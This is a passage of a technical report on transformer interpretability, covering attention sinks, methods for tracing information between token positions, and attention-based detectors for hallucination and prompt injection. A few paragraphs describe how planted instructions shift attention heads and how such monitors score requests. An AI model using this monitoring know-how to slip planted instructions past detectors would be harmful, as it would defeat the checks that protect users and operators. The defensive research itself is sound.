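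Even in Llama models, the sink may not depend entirely on the massive activation. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one coordinate of the first token's state that controls whether LLaMA-3.2-1B produces massive activations. Setting that coordinate low enough removed the massive activations and reduced the first token's share of attention in the next layer from 0.89 to about 0.46, which is still a strong sink.

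### Sinks as a result of collapsed representations

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, after which the first token's state points in nearly the same direction for every input. They attribute sinks to this collapse into one direction rather than to the softmax.

To test this, they masked some coordinates of the first token's state before it entered attention, choosing those that normalisation amplifies most. This weakened the sinks without removing them. Masking 10% of the coordinates raised the model's average score on five tests from 64.4 to 64.9. Masking all of them lowered it to 37.9, and they conclude that removing sinks completely is harmful.

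This account and that of Sun and colleagues agree on the order of events in ordinary Llama and Qwen models. The first token's state becomes nearly constant, then its key does, and strong sinks follow. They disagree about whether that is the root cause, and the models trained from scratch are better evidence on this question. A gate can remove sinks without making predictions worse, which makes sense if sinks compensate for a limitation of softmax attention. The damage Shi and colleagues saw shows that a trained model relies on its first token, but a model trained with gates might never have developed that reliance.

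The two explanations can both be right. A sink is useful to a model because of the softmax, and a nearly constant state is a convenient way to make one. Shi and colleagues noticed some attention to the first token in layer 7 before that layer's feed-forward block had produced the massive activation, and they attribute it to a state that was already rigid. If they are right, the direction of the state matters more than its size, which would help explain the early sinks in Qwen3 and the sinks in models with no massive activations.

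### When the inference is safe

Large residual values most reliably indicate attention sinks in models built like Llama 2 and Llama 3. These models use RMSNorm on the input to each block, rotary encoding, and softmax attention without gates, and they learn to predict from the beginning of a text onwards. If such a model has a massive activation at the first token in an early layer, we can be fairly confident that many heads in the following layers attend heavily to that token. The same is true of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, except that the sink may start a few layers early on short prompts.

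In GPT-2 and Pythia, a massive activation is still a useful sign that an attention sink is near, but overwriting the activation may not remove the sink.

The absence of a massive activation is weak evidence in any model whose design is unknown. Before relying on the proxy for a closed model, a researcher would need to ask the developer several things:

- whether attention uses an ordinary softmax, and whether gates act on the values or the heads' outputs
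- where the model normalises its states, and whether it also normalises block outputs, queries or keys
- which layers can attend to the whole text
- whether training included predictions near the start of a text
- whether the states supplied come from the middle layers, and whether the model has more than one residual stream

The third question matters because a sliding window can prevent later tokens from attending to the first one. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, alternates between windowed and full attention, so Yang and Song could measure its sink properly only in the full-attention layers. The last question comes from an experiment in which Vemula split the residual stream into a working stream and a protected stream, with only the protected stream determining the output. A massive activation formed in the protected stream too.

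These design choices now appear in very large models. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, use linear attention, which has no softmax pattern, and the other 24 have gates. A researcher who assumed a new closed model worked like Llama could easily be wrong.

A developer could publish each head's mean attention to the first token on ordinary text without releasing full attention patterns. These averages would identify the sink heads and show how strongly they usually attend to that token. They wouldn't show when a head stops attending to the sink and starts copying from another token, as GPT-2's induction heads do. An observer would need the attention pattern for that specific prompt, or the weights to compute it.

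## Tracing information between positions

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a language model predicts "Apple". "Beats Music" is at the start of the prompt and the prediction comes from the last token, so at least one attention head must have carried information forward. A researcher tracing the route wants to know which position the information left, which layers and heads moved it, and whether it passed through another token on the way. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) counts about $3 \times 10^{27}$ possible routes through a 28-layer model from a token 100 positions back to the last one.

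### Adding up attention weights

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to combine the patterns of all layers. They average the patterns of a layer's heads into one table $\bar A$ and, to represent the residual stream, mix in an equal share of the token itself:

$$c_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar A_{ij} + \mathbb{1}[i=j]\big)$$

Attention rollout multiplies together the attention-weight tables from each layer. For each input token, it adds up all routes to the output, weighting each route by the product of the attention weights along it. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from the input token to the output.

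Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens. In layer 1, the second token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to itself, while the third attends only to itself. In layer 2, the third token gives 0.1 of its attention to the first token, 0.6 to the second and 0.3 to itself. Rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection. This changes the third token's layer 2 weights to 0.05, 0.3 and 0.65, and the second token's layer 1 weight on the first to 0.4. The third token's rollout weight on the first is therefore $0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.17$, of which 0.12 comes through the second token.

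Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer model that decides whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, this effect had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. But the model had no causal mask, and they warned that in an ordinary language model both methods would favor early tokens unless corrected.

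Jin and colleagues found that uncorrected attention flow and rollout favor early tokens regardless of their content. They replaced words in prompts to Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and measured the change in the answer's score. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest. Rollout was nearly as biased. Both methods add up the routes from each token to the answer, and early tokens have far more routes.

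Jin and colleagues' alternative scores a token by its single best route. Each step costs $1/c_{ij}$, so one weak link makes a route expensive, and the score is one divided by the lowest total cost. In the three-token example, the methods give:

| Token | Rollout | Flow | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Second | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

Flow already ranks the first token above the second, because it adds the first token's direct route to the one through the second.

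The best-route score correlated with the measured effects at 0.52 to 0.68, while rollout, flow and distance from the answer never exceeded 0.37. Two random replacements of the same word agreed with each other at only 0.59 to 0.71, so there is little room for improvement on a single replacement. Scoring a whole prompt takes a few milliseconds once the attention patterns are available. The prompts had at most 307 tokens and one-token answers, so it's unclear how well the method would work on long documents.

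The best route from the token containing the answer was a single jump in 94–100% of prompts. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, the jump was mostly at layer 20 of 28 on artificial lookup tasks. Jin and colleagues guess that the model reads the answer where the jump occurs, but they have not tested this by intervention.

### Weighting each edge by what it writes

None of these scores takes account of what a head copies. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, instead split the state after attention into a sum of vectors, with one for the old state and one for each head and source position. A vector $z$ counts for more the closer it is to the total $y$:

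$$\text{importance}(z) \propto \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z - y\|_1,\; 0\big)$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute values of the coordinates. For example, if $(2,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ add up to $(3,1)$, the first two get shares of 60% and 40%, and the third gets 0%. To trace a route, the researcher starts at the final state, keeps the incoming edges above a threshold such as 0.04, and repeats this for each state those edges come from.

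On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this method recovered most of the heads that researchers had found by patching, along with some general-purpose heads that were active on nearly every prompt. It took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated search by patching took 8 minutes. *The Same But Different* (2024) used the method alongside path patching, which patches chosen connections between components. The two methods gave consistent results, though the information-flow circuits tended to be larger and less specific.

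The formula ignores any vector that points away from the total, as $(-1,0)$ does in the example. A head that suppresses a wrong answer could therefore be missing from the route. A strong route also doesn't mean the model is retrieving something true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that in Llama-3-8B, the vectors carried from a subject to the last token were as large for one class of false answers as for correct ones.

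### Blocking chosen edges

All of these methods describe a run without changing it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings et al., 2023) introduced attention knockout, which tests whether a prediction depends on attention from one position to another. The method sets those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of several consecutive layers, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls.

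Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 factual prompts for each of GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). Blocking the last token's attention to the subject, such as "Beats Music", lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other tokens in earlier layers lowered that probability by 35–45%. They concluded that the last token first receives the relation ("is owned by") and then uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject's state. By that point, early feed-forward blocks have added related facts to the subject's state.

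Later work has partly confirmed these findings. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found that blocking the subject caused a similar drop in Mamba models, which have no softmax attention. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that Qwen models rely more on attention than on feed-forward blocks for factual recall, unlike GPT-style models.

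Researchers now also use knockout on images and sound. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) blocks separate sets of edges to test whether information from the audio reaches an audio model's answer directly or through the text of the prompt. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses a similar method to study irrelevant images that lead a model to a wrong answer.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a small model that chooses among options that each have a name and a description. Laya scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a version they had fine-tuned followed the name 67% of the time on a sample of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. Blocking the markers' attention to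 the question, the text or the other options changed the 67% figure by less than six percentage points. Before running the experiment, they had predicted that the model would read the names earlier, in the first third of its layers.

Knockout changes more than the blocked edge, however. As *WISH* (2026) derives, the softmax scales up all the remaining weights in the row so that they still sum to one. If we block position $j$, the head's output changes by

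$$o_i' - o_i = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ij}}\,\big(o_i - W x_j\big)$$

In the head worked by hand earlier, blocking the first token raises the weights of the other two from 0.107 to 0.5 each. The output changes from $(0.893, 0.213)$ to $(0.5, 1)$. The second coordinate rises almost fivefold, even though the first token had contributed nothing to it. Some of the damage from a knockout may therefore come from the extra weight on the remaining tokens, rather than from the loss of the blocked one.

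Knockout can also miss a route that passes through an intermediate token. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked the answer position's attention to the question but noted that the question's content could still reach the answer position, because earlier layers had copied it to the punctuation and instructions in between.

### Patching one position and reading another

An observer with access only to residual-stream states can't block an attention edge. But if they can overwrite states, they can learn a lot about the routes information takes by changing the state at one position and observing the state at another.

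The simplest experiment looks for the layer where the answer stops depending on the state at one position and starts depending on the state at another. Zahedi and colleagues call this the handoff. They ran Gemma-3-4B-it on their question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and again with Oakland in place of Dallas. Copying the Oakland run's state at the city token into the Dallas run changed the answer at any layer up to 24, but not from layer 25 onwards. Copying the last token's state changed the answer only from layer 25 onwards. So by layer 25, attention had moved the information the model needed from the city token to the last token. The experiment takes 68 patched runs, one for each of two positions at each of 34 layers, and doesn't use attention patterns.

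For a full map, the observer replaces the state at position $j$ and reads position $i$ just one layer later. They can test every layer in the same run:

1. Run the prompt once and save all the states.
2. Choose a source position $j$ and run the prompt again. Before the first layer, replace the state at $j$.
3. After each layer, read the states at all later positions. Then restore the saved state everywhere except at $j$, put in a replacement there, and let the next layer run.
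4. Subtract the saved states from the readings. The difference at $i$ is the effect that $j$ had on $i$ in that layer alone.
5. Repeat for every other source position.

A prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n$ forward passes, including the first. If the interface can overwrite only one layer per run, the prompt takes $L(n-1)+1$ passes in a model with $L$ layers. For 1,000 tokens and 34 layers, the totals are 1,000 and 33,967 passes. Trying several replacements at each position multiplies the number of passes.

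The same interface can separate a direct route from a relayed one. At every layer, the observer replaces the source's state and restores the saved states of all the tokens between the source and the answer, so any change at the answer position must have come directly from the source. This deals with the problem in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* without blocking any edges.

### What the response contains

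To relate the response to the attention pattern, we consider one head, ignore normalisation, and include the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ in $M$. We add a small vector $\delta$ to the state $x_j$, where $j < i$.

Position $i$'s own state hasn't changed, so only one score in its row does, and it changes by $x_i^\top M \delta$. If a score rises by a small amount $\epsilon$, the softmax changes the weight on $j$ by $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})\epsilon$ and the weight on any other position $k$ by $-A_{ij}A_{ik}\epsilon$. Adding up the effects on the head's output $o_i$ gives

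$$\Delta o_i = A_{ij}\,W\delta \;+\; A_{ij}\,(W x_j - o_i)\,(x_i^\top M \delta)$$

The term with $W\delta$ is the new content, carried over with the old attention weight. The other term comes from the shift in attention towards or away from $j$. We can collect both into one matrix:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = A_{ij}\Big[\,W + (W x_j - o_i)\,(M^\top x_i)^\top\Big]$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ multiplies the whole bracketed expression, but the observer doesn't know the terms inside the brackets. In the worked head, a small push along the first coordinate changes the output by $(0.955, -0.335)$ per unit at the first token and by $(-0.084, 0.168)$ at the second. The first response is 5.4 times as long as the second, while the first attention weight is 7.4 times as large. Pushing along the second coordinate, which has no effect on this head's scores, gives responses of exactly 0.787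 and 0.107, which have the same ratio as the attention weights. But without $M$, the observer can't tell which pushes leave the scores unchanged.

In a real layer, the observer sees the sum of these responses over all heads, after the feed-forward block has transformed it. A clear response still proves that attention in that layer can carry information from $j$ to $i$. The absence of a response is weaker evidence, because the attention weight might be tiny, the OV map might discard that particular change, or the responses of two heads might cancel. Ranking source positions by response size doesn't rank them by attention.

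After a large replacement, the new state may also attract attention that the original never received, as the inserted word "twitter" did in GPT-2. A strong response is then evidence about how the model processes the edited prompt rather than the original one.

Many small changes could reveal much more. Suppose the observer of GPT-2 small pushes $x_j$ along each of its 768 coordinates in turn and assembles the results into a matrix $R_{ij}$, corrected for normalisation. They do the same for another source position $k$. The feed-forward block multiplies both matrices by the same factor, since that factor depends only on position $i$. Now consider

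$$R_{ij} - \lambda R_{ik}$$

If $\lambda$ equals $A^h_{ij}/A^h_{ik}$ for some head $h$, that head's OV map drops out of the difference except for a small remainder, and the rank of the matrix falls by about 60. The 12 values of $\lambda$ at which the rank falls are therefore the 12 heads' attention ratios, which the observer has found without $M$ or $W$.

The algebra is exact, but it requires the heads' output matrices to be invertible when placed side by side, as well as accurate responses to tiny changes. 16-bit states are probably too coarse. This simple version also fails in many newer models, where several heads share the same value vectors. Nobody seems to have tried it on a trained model. Still, a developer who lets outsiders overwrite high-precision states shouldn't assume that the attention patterns remain secret.

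### How far the methods agree

Khan and colleagues also patched states in Laya, so we can compare knockout with state interventions on the same questions. They copied states from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names and measured how much of the correct option's lead this restored.

| States copied | After layer 12 | After layer 15 | After layer 16 | After layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
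| Markers | 4% | 41% | 90% | 97% |
| Name tokens | 93% | 90% | 56% | 17% |

The handoff happens mainly at layer 16, in the middle of the range where knockout did the most damage. These figures are for the two sets of options used to choose components, and the handoff was slightly more gradual on the other two. Reading and overwriting states alone would have identified nearly the same layers as blocking edges. It would also have identified the source and destination correctly, since copying the description, question or text tokens restored almost nothing.

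The attention weights were a less reliable guide. Knockout usually had more effect in groups of layers where the markers attended more to the names, but among individual heads, attention to the name had no relation to how much the head mattered.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared three methods for finding the sentences in longer texts that most influenced what came later. The texts were a 14-billion-parameter model's written solutions to ten hard mathematics questions, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

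Their main method uses only text. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one that differed in meaning, then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed from that of the second set. They also used resampling to estimate each sentence's effect on particular later sentences.

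Another method looks for receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and ranks sentences by how much attention they get from these heads. A third method blocks attention to a sentence in every layer and head, then measures how much the model's predictions change for each later sentence.

| Study | What it compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Attention to names and effect of knockout, by group of layers | 0.73 |
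| Khan and colleagues | Attention to names and effect of removing the head, by head | 0.01 |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Blocked attention and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Blocked attention and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The 0.73 comes from only 13 overlapping groups of layers, so it's rough. Bogdan and colleagues consider their correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and measures something different. If an early sentence makes the model write a plan, and the plan determines the answer, resampling measures the effect of the whole chain. Blocking attention is meant to isolate the direct link, which may explain why the two methods agree better for nearby sentences. Even so, correlations of 0.2 are too low for one method to replace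 the other.

All three methods tended to single out sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step. In one solution, the model first guessed that a number had 20 binary digits, then calculated 19, identified the conflict and explained it. Blocking attention revealed links between these steps, which were dozens of sentences apart. Bogdan and colleagues caution that a sentence's position affects how much attention it gets from receiver heads, and that blocking attention puts the model in conditions that did not occur in training.

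### When later heads compensate

Removing a component often does less damage than its contribution would suggest, because later components compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and might have encouraged such backups.

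In a well-known example from GPT-2 small, the indirect-object task, a few heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence and other heads act as backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), one backup raised the score of the right name over the wrong one by 0.07 in a normal run and by 0.21 after the main heads had been removed. Yet this backup attended strongly to the right name even in the normal run, so its attention pattern makes it look like one of the main heads. Knocking out the main heads makes them look less important than they are, because the backup then contributes more.

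Some compensation occurs without any component taking over for the one removed. Some heads routinely lower the score of a word that the model is about to copy. If the copying stops, these heads have less to suppress, so the output partly recovers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separated this effect from the work of backup heads in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads one at a time. The backups contributed more with each removal, while suppression fell almost to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair comes from heads that already oppose the copying in the intact model.

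Estimates of how much a route matters can also depend on the kind of intervention. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, the backup heads responded when the researchers removed the retrieval heads entirely, but hardly at all when they cut only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the backup heads.

Patching states has the same weakness if the observer measures only the final answer. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's score, and a later head adds 2 more than usual when the first head's contribution is lost. Overwriting the source state just before the first head reads it will then lower the score by only 1. If the observer restores the original state at the next layer, the later head can read the information from the same position. Keeping the replacement in place at every later layer prevents this, but backup heads could still use copies stored at other positions unless the observer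 overwrites those too.

Reading the state one layer later avoids compensation by other heads, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and later ones haven't acted yet. This measurement doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the connection, so an observer also needs to measure the effect on the answer. Researchers with more access can freeze the attention patterns of all the other heads, as Kamath and colleagues did, but this prevents only the compensation that works by changing where heads attend.

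### Questions that states leave open

State interventions are good at showing where information came from, where it went, roughly which layer moved it, and whether it passed through another token. In practice, they don't identify which head moved the information or distinguish a change in what a head reads from a change in where it attends.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how a model joins the pieces of a split word and found that attention in an early layer carried a signal from the first piece. Three heads were responsible for most of it. Patching the value vectors at the first piece reproduced nearly all of the effect, while patching the queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect. Patching the residual-stream state at that piece would have changed the values and keys together, so it would have shown where the signal came from but not that the values carried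 it.

An auditor can find out whether an assistant took an instruction from the user or from an email without knowing what makes a head attend to a particular token. The auditor would need to know this, which depends on the head's QK map, to predict whether the same head will pick up a differently worded instruction in the next email.

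## Detectors that use attention weights, and the cost of supplying them

Researchers have used attention weights to build a detector for planted instructions and many more for hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported by its source text. These detectors are the most practical reason to supply attention patterns, because a company could run one on every request. But full patterns take a lot of storage, and a probe on the residual states might do the same job with less.

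### How the detectors work

*Attention Tracker* (2024) looks for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model should treat only as data. When an injected instruction is present, certain heads attend less from the last token to the original instruction. The detector adds up these heads' attention to the original instruction to get a focus score, and a low score signals an attack. It needs no examples of attacks to train on. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 such heads for one of IBM's Granite models.

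Attention can shift without an attack. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever Ana's email says, the model has to attend to the instructions in the email. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests the method on agents for the first time. It also replaces the fixed cutoff with a trained classifier, which makes the method somewhat more complex.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, guessed that a hallucinating model looks less at its source text and more at its own recent output. For each head, they average the attention weights on the context tokens and, separately, on the tokens generated so far. The lookback ratio is

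$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{context}}}{\bar A_{\text{context}} + \bar A_{\text{new}}}$$

If 100 context tokens share 0.6 of a head's attention and 20 new tokens share the other 0.4, the average weight per token is 0.006 for context and 0.02 for new tokens. The ratio is the context average divided by the sum of the two averages, or 0.23. A logistic regression combines the ratios of all heads, averaged over a stretch of text. An attention sink at the first token counts as context, so an inactive head can have a high ratio without using the source. The regression can learn to give such heads little weight.

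LLM-Check, another detector, uses the log-determinant of each head's attention pattern. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* that a causal pattern has only zeros above its diagonal, so its determinant is the product of the weights that tokens give themselves. If those weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the log-determinant is $\ln 0.125 \approx -2.08$. The detector averages this number over a layer's heads and does not use the weights between different tokens.

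Frasca and colleagues' detector keeps much more information. It treats the text as a graph in which each token is a node and an edge joins two tokens if any head's weight between them exceeds a threshold. Each edge carries the weights from all heads, and each node can carry the token's residual state. A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node from its neighbours, is trained to detect hallucinations. Frasca and colleagues prove that one round of updates can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired if no edges are dropped. Adding the states seemed to help mainly with hallucinations that don't involve a source text, which makes sense because the model then has no source to attend to.

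### Attention weights against residual states

Chuang and colleagues compared their detector with probes on the residual states of the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated passage as more suspicious than a random one without hallucinations (0.5 is guessing). The probe uses layer 28 of 32. "New task" means the detector was trained on question answering and tested on summaries, or the reverse.

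| Training task and unit of text | Lookback, same task | Probe, same task | Lookback, new task | Probe, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, marked passages | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Summaries, marked passages | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Questions, eight-token windows | 0.871 | 0.973 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries, eight-token windows | 0.853 | 0.952 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

The windows are more realistic because nobody marks the suspicious passages in advance. On windows, the probe did much better than the other detector on the task it was trained on, but worse on a new task, where neither did well.

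The attention detector also did better than probes when Chuang and colleagues used it to guide the model's output. They sampled eight candidate continuations at a time and kept the one the detector scored as most factual. On news summaries the detector hadn't trained on, this raised the share of accurate summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing with probes instead gave 47.5–48.9%.

Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, ran a larger comparison. They had a Qwen3 model read a source text and another model's answer, then trained classifiers on the reader's internals. These are the AUROCs with the 8-billion-parameter reader on three sets of questions:

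| What the classifier uses | RAGTruth | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple attention statistics | 0.856 | 0.660 | 0.645 |
| Each head's strongest sinks | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.803 |
| States from one middle layer | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| Sinks and states together | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.824 |

For every head, the second row uses the largest average weights that any tokens receive from the answer, but not the identity of those tokens. Adding attention statistics to the states significantly improved the F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, in four of the twelve combinations of dataset and model size, and never significantly lowered it. But the sink values cover every head in every layer, while the states come from one layer and are reduced to 64 numbers, so a better probe of the states might do as well without the attention statistics.

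*ICR Probe* (2025) likewise found that residual states detected hallucinations fairly well by themselves and that attention weights improved the result.

The evidence on transfer is more mixed. Volodichev and colleagues moved five published attention-based detectors among six sources of questions. The score of a simplified Lookback Lens fell by 0.15 on average, to 0.51. This version averages the ratios of at most ten heads, whereas the original trains on the ratios of all heads. A detector that needs no labels averaged 0.66 over the six sources. No method exceeded 0.53 on questions about financial filings. The test did not include a probe on residual states.

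*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that probes on residual-stream states transfer well from RAGTruth to HaluEval's question-answering data, with AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943, but less well to its dialogues and summaries. However, Volodichev and colleagues found that answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.970 on the question-answering data, because the hallucinated answers are mostly long sentences and the faithful ones are mostly short names. A high score on that data may therefore be weak evidence that a probe detects grounding.

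*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) found that a linear probe on states transferred between two collections of news articles and that Lookback Lens partly transferred. The heads that contributed most to the probe's hallucination signal differed between the collections. Combining signals doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on states, attention and token probabilities together, and the detectors for all six models got worse when moved between English and Arabic.

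Attention weights have a clearer advantage when a detector trained on one model is used on another. The axes of a residual stream are arbitrary, so a probe for one model is meaningless in another. In any model, an attention weight is the share of one token's attention that goes to another, although the heads still have to be matched between models. Chuang and colleagues matched them by fitting a linear map from the heads of Llama-2-13B to those of the 7B model. On questions, the 7B detector scored 0.806 on the larger model, against 0.933 for a detector trained on the larger model. *LEMON* (2026) aims to monitor new models from their attention maps without retraining.

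On this evidence, attention weights are a useful supplement to residual-stream states, and sometimes a substitute, for catching answers that a source doesn't support. A company that already runs probes would gain a little accuracy on some data by adding attention weights. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to supply them.

### Why the patterns are usually never stored

Four of the 20 papers in Blum and colleagues' survey use attention weights, which gives some idea of demand. They are Lookback Lens, LLM-Check, Frasca and colleagues' detector, and a study of text that makes models ignore their safety training. The survey's representative set of ten methods includes one to represent all four. The survey may understate how useful attention patterns are, since researchers tend to build on what their software lets them read.

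The obvious obstacle is size. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 patterns, and on a text of 10,000 tokens each has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. At two bytes per entry, that comes to

$$32 \times 32 \times 10{,}000^2 \times 2 \approx 205 \text{ GB}$$

or half as much without the zeros above the diagonal. If the residual states have 4,096 dimensions, one set per layer takes $32 \times 10{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 2$ bytes, about 2.6 GB. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, calculate a similar 1.97 GB for a model with 80 layers and 8,192 dimensions on 1,500 tokens. For short texts, the patterns are actually the smaller of the two. In the example, each token has 4,096 numbers of state per layer and 32 attention weights per visible position, so full tables overtake the states at 128 tokens. After that, doubling the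 text doubles the states but quadruples the patterns.

Even the company running the model normally has no attention patterns to save, because the standard code, FlashAttention, computes attention in blocks inside the processor's small, fast memory and keeps only running totals. For example, suppose the head we worked through by hand earlier, whose scores were 2, 0 and 0, has its first two tokens in one block and the third in another.

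1. The highest score so far is 2. The code subtracts it from both scores and takes exponentials, which gives 1 and 0.135. It stores their sum, 1.135, and the running output $v_1 + 0.135\,v_2$.
2. It discards the scores and loads the third token, whose exponential is also 0.135. The sum becomes 1.271 and the output $v_1 + 0.135\,v_2 + 0.135\,v_3$.
3. It divides the output by 1.271. The result is $0.787\,v_1 + 0.107\,v_2 + 0.107\,v_3$, exactly as before.

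If a later block had contained a higher score, the code would have scaled the earlier totals down to match. It never writes out the row (0.787, 0.107, 0.107), and it can't compute the final weights until it has processed the last block. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for copying internal values out of running models. The tool can read the residual stream, queries, keys and values, but the paper lists attention scores and patterns as inaccessible.

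### Ways to recover what the fast code discards

Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to export only the weights above a threshold. This works because a token's provisional weight can only fall as the code processes more tokens. After the first block above, the second token has a provisional weight of 0.135/1.135, or 0.119, and its final weight is 0.107. With a threshold of 0.11, the code records the second token as a candidate, then removes it in a final check. It never records the third token, whose provisional weight starts below the threshold.

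Weights in a row sum to one, so at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01. Keeping only those weights reduces the table for the 10,000-token text to at most a hundredth of its entries. On Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000 tokens of input, the modified code added 4.9% to the time per generated token, whereas recomputing the scores separately added 22.7%. The export would miss diffuse attention. A head that spread its attention evenly over 10,000 tokens would give each of them 0.0001, so its exported rows would be empty.

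Detectors often need only summaries of a row, and FlashAttention can accumulate many of these along with its other totals. The largest weight is one divided by the final sum, here 1/1.271 = 0.787. The share of attention on the prompt and the entropy of the row (a measure of how spread out it is) each take one extra running total. The total attention that a token receives requires a second pass over the scores, because it adds up entries from many rows, each with its own final sum. The sink values that did best in the comparison are of this kind.

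Volodichev and colleagues computed the statistics behind five detectors, including one for attention sinks, for every head of Qwen3-8B. This was done only for the rows of the answer and added 16% to the time for a 2,000-token text and 1.4% for a 35,000-token one. Part of the added time is a fixed delay of about 60 milliseconds per run, so the percentage is higher for small models, and Qwen3-0.6B took about 170% longer at 2,000 tokens. On a 7,200-token text with an unusually long answer, their code added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB of memory, compared with 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB for the usual approach of building the attention tables layer by layer. Their code was also far more accurate, because the usual approach rounds every weight to 16 bits before summarising.

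A third option is to save queries and keys and compute attention weights from them later. Ko and colleagues' vLLM Hook, an IBM add-on for the model-serving program vLLM, does this for heads the user selects. They describe the slowdown as small but give no figure. In the 10,000-token example, the queries and keys of every head would take about 5.2 GB, twice as much as the states, or less in models whose heads share keys. The focus score requires only one query per selected head because it uses just the last row of each pattern.

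Yu and colleagues found that reading queries and keys at 16-bit precision slightly changed the model's output, because it kept the software from merging some operations. Reading residual states left the output identical. Their tool slowed batch processing by 0.4–6.8%.

Anyone who has the weights can also store the states and recompute a single head. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a model that controls a robot arm. One head in layer 12 attends to the object the arm is about to reach for. The program saves that layer's inputs, multiplies them by the head's query and key weights, and computes only the attention weights between actions and the camera image. This takes 0.8 milliseconds per query, fast enough to use at every movement. The safety system then steers the arm around everything except the target.

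### Layers with no softmax pattern

In some newer layers there is no pattern to recover. A linear-attention layer leaves out the softmax, so instead of comparing each query with every earlier key, it can keep one running matrix per head:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad o_i = S_i q_i = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i^\top k_j)\, v_j$$

The matrix is useful because it stays the same size however long the text is. The sum on the right shows that we can still assign a number $q_i^\top k_j$ to every pair of tokens, but we can't read these numbers as shares of attention, because they can be negative and needn't sum to 1. For example, the keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ with the query $(2,-1)$ at the third token give implied weights of 2, −1 and 1, which sum to 2. An entropy or a lookback ratio computed from such weights would mean little.

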